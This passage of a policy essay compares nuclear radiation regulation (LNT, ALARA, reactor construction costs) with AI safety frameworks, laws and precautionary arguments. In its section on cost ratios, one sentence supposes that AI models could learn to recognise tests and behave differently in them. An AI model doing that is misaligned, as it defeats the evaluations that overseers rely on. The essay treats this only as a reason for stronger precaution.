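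In both fields, safety rules seem harder to abandon once companies have spent money turning them into equipment and daily routines. American nuclear companies objected to the NRC's 2014 update partly because they had already built their programmes around the existing rules. Anthropic likewise kept the ASL-3 safeguards it had built and dropped promises about safeguards it had not.

None of these explanations covers every case. AI rules probably change easily mainly because companies can rewrite their own policies. Competition pushes companies to loosen them, and visible failures push companies to tighten them. The NRC was more insulated from both pressures until the president intervened. Two or three companies over three years are too few cases to separate these causes with confidence.

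### What the law holds in place

The law now requires some of what AI companies used to do voluntarily. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

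These laws make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework but hardly restrict what the framework contains. A company may replace a strict threshold with a lenient one as long as it explains why. An American agency has a stricter duty when it changes a rule, because a court can reject its explanation as inadequate. The penalty is also small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, though a company might worry more about a public lawsuit.

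The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, a duty that a company can't remove by editing its policy. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice must also send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and explain any changes. Since August 2026 the office has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But companies still choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the office would have to argue that a weaker framework no longer meets the general duty.

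Companies can also keep the document the law covers separate from their voluntary policy. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the same purpose, and said its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond current legal requirements. So the law may not stop OpenAI from dropping those extra practices.

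Both companies now want governments to do more. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act together and governments to intervene so that safety keeps up with capabilities. Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI can speed up its own development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of development. A law that applied to every leading developer would remove Anthropic's main stated reason for dropping its pause commitment, but an American law alone would not cover developers in China.

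## Small harms to many people and rare catastrophes

Regulators use the linear no-threshold (LNT) model for small risks to large numbers of people. Most capability thresholds for AI address rare catastrophes. AI-assisted biological attacks would kill nobody in most years, but a single successful one could kill millions. A default that works for small, widespread harms may not work for rare catastrophes, even if both cause the same number of deaths on average.

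### Two hazards with ten expected deaths a year

Suppose a region's water contains a trace of radioactivity that gives each of 10 million people a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer every year. Under LNT, that risk corresponds to a dose of about 0.02 mSv (2 mrem) a year. Suppose also that a laboratory keeps a virus that has a one-in-10-million chance each year of escaping and killing 100 million people. Both hazards cause ten expected deaths a year, so at the NRC's value of a statistical life, removing either is worth $126 million a year.

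The two risks differ most in how easily researchers could discover that an estimate is wrong. If the water is 100 times as dangerous as experts think, it kills 1,000 people a year. About 20,000 of the 10 million would die of cancer each year anyway, so researchers would have a fair chance of eventually noticing the increase. If the virus is 100 times as likely to escape as experts think, it also causes 1,000 expected deaths a year, but researchers would almost certainly see no sign of the error because an escape would still be very unlikely.

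A very low probability is also easier to get badly wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

**P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)**

In the illustration, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The probability that the virus escapes then rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1.1 in a million, and expected deaths rise from 10 to 110 a year. The same chance of a flaw changes the water estimate much less. If the water is 100 times as dangerous when the estimate is flawed, expected deaths rise only from 10 to about 11.

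A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The other input, the chance of escape if the argument is flawed, is closer to a guess. If it were only 1 in a million, the correction would add just 1% to the original estimate. The formula therefore doesn't show that every reassuring estimate is far too low, but it does show that assessors have to consider what happens if their reasoning is wrong. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion would make the estimate less vulnerable to a flaw in the first.

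We can learn very little from experience about the chance that the virus will escape. A century would pass without a disaster 99.999% of the time if the chance were 1 in 10 million per year, and 99% of the time if it were 1 in 10,000, although expected deaths in the second case would be 10,000 a year. Researchers can't count the cancers from 0.02 mSv either, but they can study people who received much larger doses and extrapolate to smaller ones.

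Finally, a regulator who learns that the water is worse than expected can have it filtered. Some people who have already drunk it will still develop cancer, but filtering prevents further harm. If the virus escapes and kills 100 million people, improving the rules afterward can't undo those deaths.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the usual name for acting before the evidence is complete. It has more than twenty definitions, which differ mainly in how they treat cost and the burden of proof. The best-known weak version comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage.

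A group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote a stronger version, the Wingspread Statement, in 1998. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, leaves out cost, and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. In 2002 the president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth went further, telling the US Senate that society should prevent such activities "until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

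Radiation protection combines parts of the weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle. LNT puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants less protection, as the Wingspread Statement does, while ALARA takes cost into account, as the Rio Declaration does.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the strong version. His *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) calls the weak version sensible but the strong one "paralyzing", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients die while they wait for good ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein also questions whether a no-threshold default is precautionary, because reducing low doses of a substance would cause deaths if those doses are good for people. He thinks people who find clear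 advice in the strong principle are usually looking at only some of the risks.

*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) replies that putting the burden of proof on companies requires them to research the risks of their products. That is an advantage for AI, where developers know their models best and can pay for tests. But it only partly answers Sunstein, because a burden of proof determines who has to do the research. If both releasing and withholding a product could kill people, a regulator still has to compare the risks of each.

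Sunstein writes that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves "extremely serious attention", though that is only one expected death. He also notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble costs slightly less on average. By the same reasoning, a government could sensibly spend more on containing the virus than on cleaning the water.

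In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein endorses extra precautions against both irreversible and catastrophic harms. When harm is irreversible and poorly understood, he thinks regulators should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) adds a political reason for precaution, since officials tend to put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future.

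### How lopsided the costs must be

The weak precautionary principle doesn't specify when a regulator should act at once and when it should wait for more evidence. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) works this out for AI using signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions based on unreliable tests.

A regulator can make two mistakes. It can stop a harmless innovation, and society loses the benefits, or it can allow a harmful one, and society suffers the damage. Each mistake has an expected cost, which is its cost multiplied by the probability that the innovation is harmless or harmful. The regulator also has a test that gives dangerous innovations higher scores on average, but the scores of safe and dangerous ones overlap. Kaivanto measures how well the test separates them with a number called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

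**d′ = (average score if dangerous − average score if safe) / standard deviation**

The regulator intervenes if the score is above a cutoff, which is chosen to minimize the total expected loss. The greater the loss from allowing a harmful innovation, the lower the cutoff should be. If that loss is large enough compared with the loss from blocking a harmless innovation, almost any score would lead to intervention, so the regulator should intervene immediately rather than wait for the score. Kaivanto calls this a red light. If the losses are equally lopsided in the other direction, the regulator should give a green light. In the amber zone between them, it should wait and monitor.

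Kaivanto gives no cost ratios for AI, but his formula makes it possible to calculate how lopsided the costs must be. Suppose the regulator counts waiting as pointless when even a harmless innovation would have no more than a 0.3% chance of scoring low enough to be allowed. The expected cost of wrongly allowing the innovation must then exceed the expected cost of wrongly stopping it by a factor of at least e^(2.75d′ + d′²/2):

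| d′ | Chance that a dangerous innovation scores higher than a safe one | Cost ratio needed to act without waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (the test is useless) | Anything above 1 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 76% | 26 |
| 2 | 92% | 1,800 |

Good tests make it harder to justify acting early, because their results are worth waiting for. If models learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them, the tests discriminate less well (d′ falls) and the case for immediate precautions gets stronger.

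Suppose that an AI model, like the virus, has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 100 million people, and that d′ is 1. The expected cost of wrongly allowing it is $126 million. A regulator should act without waiting only if wrongly intervening would cost less than about $5 million. A narrow filter on dangerous questions might cost that little, but keeping a frontier model off the market would cost far more. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the limit rises to about $5 billion.

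Whether precaution makes sense therefore depends on the measure. This supports Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions to add safeguards to models they couldn't show were safe, rather than withhold the models. It doesn't settle whether either company should have gone further, because that depends on a probability nobody can estimate well.

Kaivanto thinks his model fits general-purpose AI systems poorly, because they have so many possible uses and misuses that nobody can list the consequences of a wrong decision. He also expects interest groups to dispute every input. People who don't trust the tests at all will act as if d′ were zero, and will want either a ban or no restrictions, depending on which mistake they think is worse.

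### Ruin and fat tails

The model also requires both losses to be finite. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that some harms, which they call "ruin", should count as infinite. Ruin is a loss from which a whole system can never recover, such as human extinction. No benefit can outweigh an infinite loss, however unlikely, so they would avoid any action that carries a real risk of ruin.

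They argue that small risks add up when people keep taking them. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but someone who takes it 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of being ruined. A developer that judges each new AI model separately could overlook this. But the total can stay small if the risk falls fast enough from one model to the next. If each model carried half the risk of the one before, an endless series starting at 1 in 10,000 would add up to only about 1 in 5,000.

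Another argument depends on whether a single event can cause most of the total harm. Heart attacks are "thin-tailed", meaning no single day could account for most of a year's deaths. Pandemics and financial crises are "fat-tailed", meaning the largest event can do more harm than all the others combined. An average from quiet years is therefore a poor guide to their risk. Taleb and colleagues give the example of the calm decades before the 2008 crash, which misled people who relied on historical data. With fat-tailed risks, doubts about a model are also a reason for more caution, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

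They also argue that harm usually grows faster than its cause. A large stone does more damage than pebbles of the same total weight, and destroying all of humanity would be much more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it. LNT instead treats harm as proportional to dose, so it predicts the same number of cancers whether one person receives 1,000 mSv (100 rem) or a thousand people receive 1 mSv (100 mrem) each. This may overstate the harm from small radiation doses, and extrapolating the same way from small accidents would probably understate the harm from the largest catastrophes.

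The argument from infinite harm covers fewer cases than it may seem to. The virus would kill just over 1% of humanity, which would be horrifying but not ruin in this sense. Taleb and colleagues exclude small amounts of nuclear energy because its dangers are local and well studied, and recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. They apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops because these can spread uncontrollably. Sunstein uses the same crops as an example against the principle, because cheaper and healthier food could save many lives.

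### Tiny probabilities and the victims of delay

If a harm is infinite, any probability above zero is enough to forbid an action. Somebody could then stop almost anything by describing a terrible enough outcome, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Stopping AI might also carry some small chance of ruin, for instance if an advanced model would have helped prevent a deadly pandemic. With infinite losses on both sides, the calculation gives no answer, and Sunstein's objection applies again.

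*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this is irrelevant to AI, because the estimated probabilities are far from tiny. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several estimates. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave each of 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical countermeasures.

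These estimates are opinions, and nobody can check them against a record of past catastrophes. But even if they are a hundred times too high, the risk is well above the 1 in 10 million of the virus example. Pascal's mugging is therefore a weak objection to taking AI catastrophes seriously. It is a stronger objection in a decision about one model, because the estimates cover the whole technology and a single release may add only a small part of the risk.

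A harder objection is that delaying a model also delays its benefits. Suppose a model with the same risk as the virus would also help doctors save 1,000 people a year. Banning it would prevent 10 expected deaths a year and cause 1,000. Even with the corrected estimate of 110, the ban would cause about nine times as many deaths as it prevented. The two numbers would be equal if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000 per year, and a century without a disaster couldn't show whether the true chance was above or below that.

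The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this argument much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will eventually die and such an AI might give them longer and better lives. Considering only the interests of existing people, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Still, according to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reprints, the best plan is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

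The restriction to existing people matters a great deal, because most of the loss from extinction would be the lives of people not yet born. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that he left out the perspective of minimising existential risk and that a final judgement would have to include it. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls it "abhorrent" to argue for faster AI development in present circumstances. Bostrom shows that delay can cause deaths on a large scale, but not that people who would rather avoid the risk of developing superintelligence should have to bear it because others want to go ahead.

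### How nuclear regulators deal with catastrophes

Nuclear regulators rely mainly on defence in depth, and not on LNT, to prevent reactor accidents. Defence in depth means never depending entirely on a single safeguard. Engineers try to prevent the failures that start accidents, install backup systems that work in different ways, put several physical barriers around the radioactive material, and prepare an emergency response in case all of these fail.

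Analysts also use probabilistic risk assessment, the method the NRC uses to compare reactors with its safety goals, to look for any single cause that could disable several of these layers together. In a policy statement in the Federal Register (1995), the NRC encouraged wider use of the method but said it would support defence in depth, not replace it.

The NRC treated LNT separately in the same statement. It wanted accident estimates to be "as realistic as practicable" and hoped they would expose unnecessary caution in its rules, but when one commenter asked it to abandon LNT, it defended the model as a basis for radiation protection standards. LNT matters in accident analysis mainly at the last step, when analysts estimate how many cancers a release of radiation would cause, and doesn't help them estimate whether the cooling system will fail.

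These tools have also proved inadequate. Hossein Nourbakhsh, who works for the NRC's reactor safety advisory committee, gives his own view of them in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*. Designers had to show that a plant could withstand a set list of accidents, but few direct requirements covered worse ones, with several failures at once. Regulators assumed that defence in depth made such accidents very unlikely. After three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, an NRC task force recommended explicit requirements for accidents beyond the list. Regulators had also tended to treat accidents less likely than about 1 in a million as not credible, and on that basis would have dismissed the virus, at 1 in 10 million.

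Defence in depth is easier to apply to AI than a numerical default, because a developer can add safeguards such as filters and account monitoring without knowing the probability of disaster. If a filter and a monitor each miss 1 in 10 attacks independently, only 1 in 100 gets past both. But if the same trick gets past both, the second layer adds no protection against it. Attackers look for such tricks, so AI developers can rely on independence less than reactor designers can.

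Nourbakhsh writes that even for reactors, analysts can't model how the quality of an organisation affects safety. A full probabilistic assessment of AI would have far less data. But mapping the ways safeguards could fail is useful even if the final probability is unreliable, because it can reveal a weakness that several safeguards share.

Neither tool removes the need to decide how much protection is enough. The NRC's advisory committee warned in 1999 that defence in depth needs limits, and that these should depend on how uncertain the risk is. Otherwise an agency could always ask for one more barrier, much as it can ask for one more cut in dose under ALARA. Still, for a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, these tools are a closer nuclear precedent than LNT, because they are meant to prevent rare disasters.

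### AI harms that resemble small doses

Some AI harms are more like the contaminated water. Suppose people ask chatbots a billion health questions a week, and 1 in 10 million answers leads to a serious injury. That is 100 injuries a week, and halving the error rate or the number of questions would halve that number. Biased decisions by hiring software and air pollution from the power plants that supply data centres also affect many people a little at a time. For harms like these, a company can reasonably assume that total harm is proportional to use and keep reducing the harm until further reductions aren't worth the cost.

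AI regulation may not need default assumptions about small harms for long. An auditor can give hiring software thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or race, which is much easier than detecting the cancers caused by a radiation dose of 0.02 mSv. A default should be temporary where harm is this easy to measure directly.

Assuming that harm grows in a straight line can also underestimate diffuse harm. If AI replaces 1% of workers, most of them may find other jobs, but if it replaces 10% within a year, they will compete for the same vacancies and the harm could be much more than ten times as great. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with practical countermeasures, at 12% for environmental harm and 11% for inequality and unemployment, similar to the 12% they gave weapons and cyberattacks.

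## The argument that AI rules will repeat the overregulation of nuclear power

Many opponents of AI regulation cite nuclear power as a warning. They think that excessive caution crippled a safe and useful technology in the 1970s and that governments are about to do the same to AI.

### The argument and its proponents

The investor Marc Andreessen made an early version of the argument in two essays in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he criticised people who demand precautions on the grounds that he and others "cannot rule out future catastrophic consequences of AI". Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) claimed that the precautionary principle was invented to stop the spread of civilian nuclear power, which he called "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He also wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives",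 and called such deaths "a form of murder". Legal scholars usually trace the principle to West German pollution policy, but the argument doesn't depend on the principle's origin.

Congress has since heard similar claims about nuclear power. The energy writer Alex Epstein told a House committee that "crushing, irrational regulation made nuclear expensive or impossible to build", according to the transcript in Capitalism Magazine's *How to Unleash Small Modular Reactors* (2025). At a House hearing on the growth of AI, Lambermont of the Competitive Enterprise Institute called America's slow reactor construction "entirely a policy choice". Both were asking for looser rules for nuclear power, not for AI.

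A June 2026 opinion piece on the website of WCBM, a Baltimore radio station, likened the current approach to AI to nuclear regulation. It blamed fear after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl for limiting the use of nuclear power, and recommended letting AI develop first and then working with industry experts on minimal rules. A 2026 article in the Washington Examiner also criticized the retreat from light-touch AI policy, calling it "a textbook overcorrection", but its main comparison was with the internet.

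Few of these writers spell out every step. A careful version of the argument would go like this:

1. Radiation rules were stricter than the science required.
2. They made reactors too expensive to build.
3. Power companies burned coal and gas instead, which killed people and warmed the climate.
4. AI regulators have the same incentives, so their rules will go the same way.

The last step rests on a shared incentive as well as a historical analogy. Like the NRC's officials, an AI regulator could expect blame for a disaster, such as an attack that a model made possible, but not for a medicine that its rules delayed by years.

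### Whether the rules were too strict

Studies can't settle whether small doses of radiation cause cancer, so the science did not require either the linear no-threshold (LNT) model or a looser one. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) defends LNT and the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) against their critics, and presents the current campaign to loosen nuclear rules as a way to serve the AI industry.

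The complaint is more convincing about the way many companies applied ALARA, although some of their extra spending also saved labour.

Much nuclear regulation also has little to do with small doses. It is meant to prevent accidents, and some of it followed real ones, such as the 1975 fire that burned a room full of electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that such experience at least partly justifies the stricter standards that followed, but considers it unknown whether the overall growth in regulation was worth the cost.

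### What happened to construction costs

In a 2016 study, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. They used "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built instantly, with no interest to pay. American costs rose steeply, costs in several other countries rose much less, and South Korea's fell. They concluded that rising costs are not inherent in nuclear technology.

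If other countries could build reactors without such a steep rise in cost, something about the United States must have made them expensive there, which helps the proponents of the argument. Pielke argues in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the best-documented cause is safety rules that changed during construction. The number of official guides on reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. Reactors that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and later opened had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

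Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, rejected the study's conclusion. They pointed out that costs clearly fell in the modern era in only one of the seven countries, South Korea, and that its figures came from its own nuclear utility without an independent audit. The French figures left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs. Koomey and colleagues also thought that the small demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s, which got cheaper, had little bearing on the much larger later plants.

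They objected mainly that overnight costs leave out interest. Interest made up about 65% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1970s, compared with about 35% for plants begun a decade earlier. A plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion would therefore have cost about $1.5 billion in total at the earlier share and $2.9 billion at the later one. Delays, whatever their cause, add interest that overnight costs don't include.

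The Breakthrough Institute has since published the data, which answers one of the critics' complaints, but the audit is still missing. The Korean figures are still evidence that costs need not rise as they did in America, though weaker than they first appear. Koomey and colleagues agree that Three Mile Island raised costs, partly through new rules. They add that 40% of American project cancellations came before the accident, so the industry was already in trouble.

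### How much of the rise came from safety rules

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, tried to separate the causes. They first looked at 107 American plants and found that overnight costs slightly more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Building the same design repeatedly didn't lower costs, and for three of the four most common standard designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

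The study then divided the cost of one type of plant into 61 items and compared their costs in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase. These included engineers at head office, supervisors on site, temporary buildings, and payroll taxes and insurance. Pielke's summary describes these costs as including the reviews needed to meet changing requirements, but the study doesn't give the share of the 72% that came from regulation. It quotes a government database, which listed the causes as new regulations, companies' reactions to them, constantly changing designs, too little engineering before construction began, and low morale.

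Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated a share for safety rules in only one part of the plant, the containment building. This is the airtight steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. They modelled its cost from the quantity of materials, their prices, wages and how fast crews worked, and then used engineering records to assign each change to a cause. For 1976 to 2017, the results were roughly these:

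| Cause | Share of the increase in the building's direct cost |
|---|---|
| Safety inspections and checks that slowed work on site | 30% |
| Less productive work for other reasons, such as poor morale or missing materials | 40% |
| Research, development and design changes | 30% |

The true share for safety could be higher, because some of the design changes were also meant to make plants safer. The biggest addition to the building's cost after 1987 was a steel shell five times as thick as before. The manufacturer had adopted a design that could cool itself in an emergency without an operator, and it wanted the plant to be simpler and easier to build as well as safer. But the building accounted for only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so the same shares may not apply to the whole plant.

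### Dose rules, accident rules and bad management

None of these studies gives a separate share for radiation-dose rules. Those rules must account for some shielding and monitoring costs, but the NRC couldn't estimate the shielding costs even when it proposed dropping ALARA in 2026. The changes that disrupted construction in the 1970s mostly concerned other things, such as fire protection, testing of steel and concrete, and environmental reviews. After a 1971 court decision, regulators revised their environmental rules, affecting 88 reactors that were being planned or built.

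Replacing LNT with a threshold model would have left most of these requirements in place, because a regulator who believed in a threshold of 100 mSv (10 rem) would still want to prevent a meltdown. The history of construction costs is therefore poor evidence against the cautious assumption about small doses.

Poor management also raised costs. A study of workers at American nuclear sites found that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, overcrowded work areas, and crews getting in each other's way. Over the period Eash-Gates and colleagues studied, the amount of material that workers installed per hour fell by about 14% across the construction industry, and five to six times as quickly in nuclear construction.

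The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion and took 14 and 15 years to complete. Lambermont contrasts this with seven years for a large reactor in China, but regulation can't explain all of the difference. According to the Energy Department report that Pielke cites, builders started with too little of the engineering done, received prefabricated sections late and incomplete, and relied on an inexperienced workforce. They also had to redo work on components that failed tests 40% to 80% of the time.

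Construction costs also varied widely under the same regulator. St Lucie 2 in Florida, under construction during the Three Mile Island accident, took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt of capacity. The most expensive American plants of that generation cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt.

Still, bad management and regulation are hard to separate. A crew may be waiting for materials because a manager forgot to order them, or because a new rule made the old ones unusable. Safety rules, especially ones that changed during construction, probably made American reactors substantially more expensive. The evidence doesn't support Epstein's stronger claim that regulation alone priced them out of the market, and almost none of it is about dose limits.

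### The lives that nuclear power might have saved

The best evidence on this comes from Germany, which shut almost half of its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated how the country would have produced its electricity if the plants had stayed open, and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated that air pollution from the extra coal killed about 1,100 people a year (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives*, 2020). They put the total cost at $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths. The published version (2022) gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion, with deaths still the largest part.

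LNT can be used to show how much worse coal was. At the ICRP's risk estimate of 5% per sievert, a collective dose of 22 million person-mSv (2.2 million person-rem) a year would be needed to cause 1,100 deaths. That is about 0.27 mSv (27 mrem) a year for every person in Germany, more than 20 times the dose that even the most exposed neighbour of most American nuclear facilities receives from their emissions. An official who believed LNT completely, but also counted deaths from coal, would have kept the reactors running. Jarvis and colleagues also found that even the largest estimates of the savings on accident risk and waste disposal were far below $12 billion.

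The German plants already existed, however, and politicians closed them because of an accident abroad. Their closure shows that giving up nuclear power can kill people, but not that radiation rules did so. It is harder to estimate what the world lost from reactors that nobody built. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, starts from the falling costs and accelerating construction of the 1960s and finds that the world missed out on substantial benefits after that trend reversed. The size of those benefits depends largely on whether the trend could have lasted. If Koomey and colleagues are right that early reactors are a poor guide to later ones, costs might have stopped falling under any rules.

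*Regulations based on vibes don't work*, a 2025 opinion piece, calls the failure to expand nuclear power a moral tragedy and points to more than 8 million deaths a year from fossil fuel pollution. This argument is much too broad, because a large part of that pollution comes from vehicles, factories and heating, and more reactors would have prevented only some of it.

The loss from forgoing nuclear power also depends on what other energy sources are available. The economist John Quiggin (2023) replied to Andreessen that solar power is a far better example of technological progress, because the world now adds almost as much solar capacity each year as the total capacity of all its nuclear plants. This comparison overstates solar's contribution, because a gigawatt of solar panels produces much less electricity a year than a gigawatt of nuclear power. But a reactor cancelled today is less likely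 to lead to decades of extra coal burning than one cancelled in 1978. The proponents are probably right that more nuclear power would have saved many lives in those earlier decades.

### Whether AI is on the same path

AI rules are far lighter than nuclear rules. A company needs permission from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build or run a reactor. California and European Union laws require AI developers to follow safety frameworks, but the developers still largely write these frameworks themselves, and some have loosened their voluntary commitments.

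Investment in AI has also grown rapidly while these rules were taking effect, so they haven't made it unaffordable. But this growth doesn't rule out later overregulation, since nuclear capacity grew rapidly in the 1960s, before most of the costly rules were adopted.

A more important difference is that developers can change software after releasing it, while a builder who has poured the wrong concrete has to break it up. Anthropic, for example, retrained Claude Fable 5's overly broad biology filter after release. But a company can do this only for models it keeps on its own computers. If it publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't add a safeguard to the copies later.

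Accidents also damaged nuclear power. CNAS (2025), a security policy think tank, cites a statistical analysis that linked Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl, countries were over 90% less likely to build nuclear plants than before. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but by 1984 nearly two thirds opposed it. These figures can't isolate the effect of the accidents, since many American projects had already failed. But they suggest that an industry can suffer badly from too few safeguards as well as too many.

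A proponent could reply that Three Mile Island released little radiation, so the reaction did the damage rather than the accident itself. That may be true, but AI companies can expect a similar reaction if one of their models causes a disaster. A rule that prevents the first disaster could therefore save the industry from much stricter rules.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) also rejects the common claim that a country must remove safety rules to win a race in AI. Abiri accepts that AI raises real national security problems but thinks they call for stronger regulation. A former safety lead at OpenAI goes further and wants governments to treat AI like nuclear power, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a frontier model is released (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). If a government did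 this, critics could no longer answer the overregulation argument by pointing out that AI rules are light.

### Whether early rules set the path

Proponents can reply to most of these differences that early rules matter because of what they lead to. Nuclear regulation was also fairly light at first. Once an agency exists, it can add requirements one at a time, each reasonable, and the NRC's record suggests that established rules are hard to change. In his 2025 testimony to Congress, Thierer quoted a related warning that "paperwork favors the powerful", because large companies can afford it and small ones can't. If so, the leading developers might come to like the rules.

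Early rules may also address the wrong danger. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) gives the example of steam trains. Officials worried that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour but overlooked the risk that boilers could explode. The article concludes that AI rules should be tentative.

These are good reasons to make rules easy to revise, for example by giving them an expiry date, but weaker reasons to have no rules. The American reactors with the worst cost increases had a different problem: many requirements arrived late. Companies quickly built much larger reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, regulators tried to catch up, and builders had to change plants they had already started. Following WCBM's advice to let AI develop first and write the rules afterwards would risk repeating that problem.

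### Which AI rules the warning fits

The comparison is much better for some kinds of rule than for others:

| AI rule | Closest nuclear equivalent | How well the warning fits |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents | Keeping records for inspectors | Poorly, because this costs little compared with training a frontier model |
| Filters on dangerous questions | Shielding | Poorly for narrow filters, better for ones that block a whole subject |
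| A duty to keep reducing risk, with no stated stopping point | ALARA as many companies applied it | Fairly well |
| Official approval before release, with requirements that can change during development | Reactor licensing in the 1970s | Well |
| A long ban on advanced models | Germany's phase-out | It depends on how dangerous the models are |

A regulator could require approval before an AI model's release without repeating the problems of reactor licensing. It could set the requirements before a company starts an expensive training run, and change them during the run only if it found a serious new danger. Unlike many American reactor builders, the developer would then know what it had to build.

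A ban is the hardest case to assess. Jarvis and colleagues could use pollution data to estimate deaths from coal and compare them with estimates of accident costs. The gap was so large that errors were unlikely to reverse it. Nobody has comparable figures for how many deaths a ban on advanced AI would cause or prevent. Andreessen may be right that slowing AI down will cause some deaths, but he would also need to show that going faster won't cause more.
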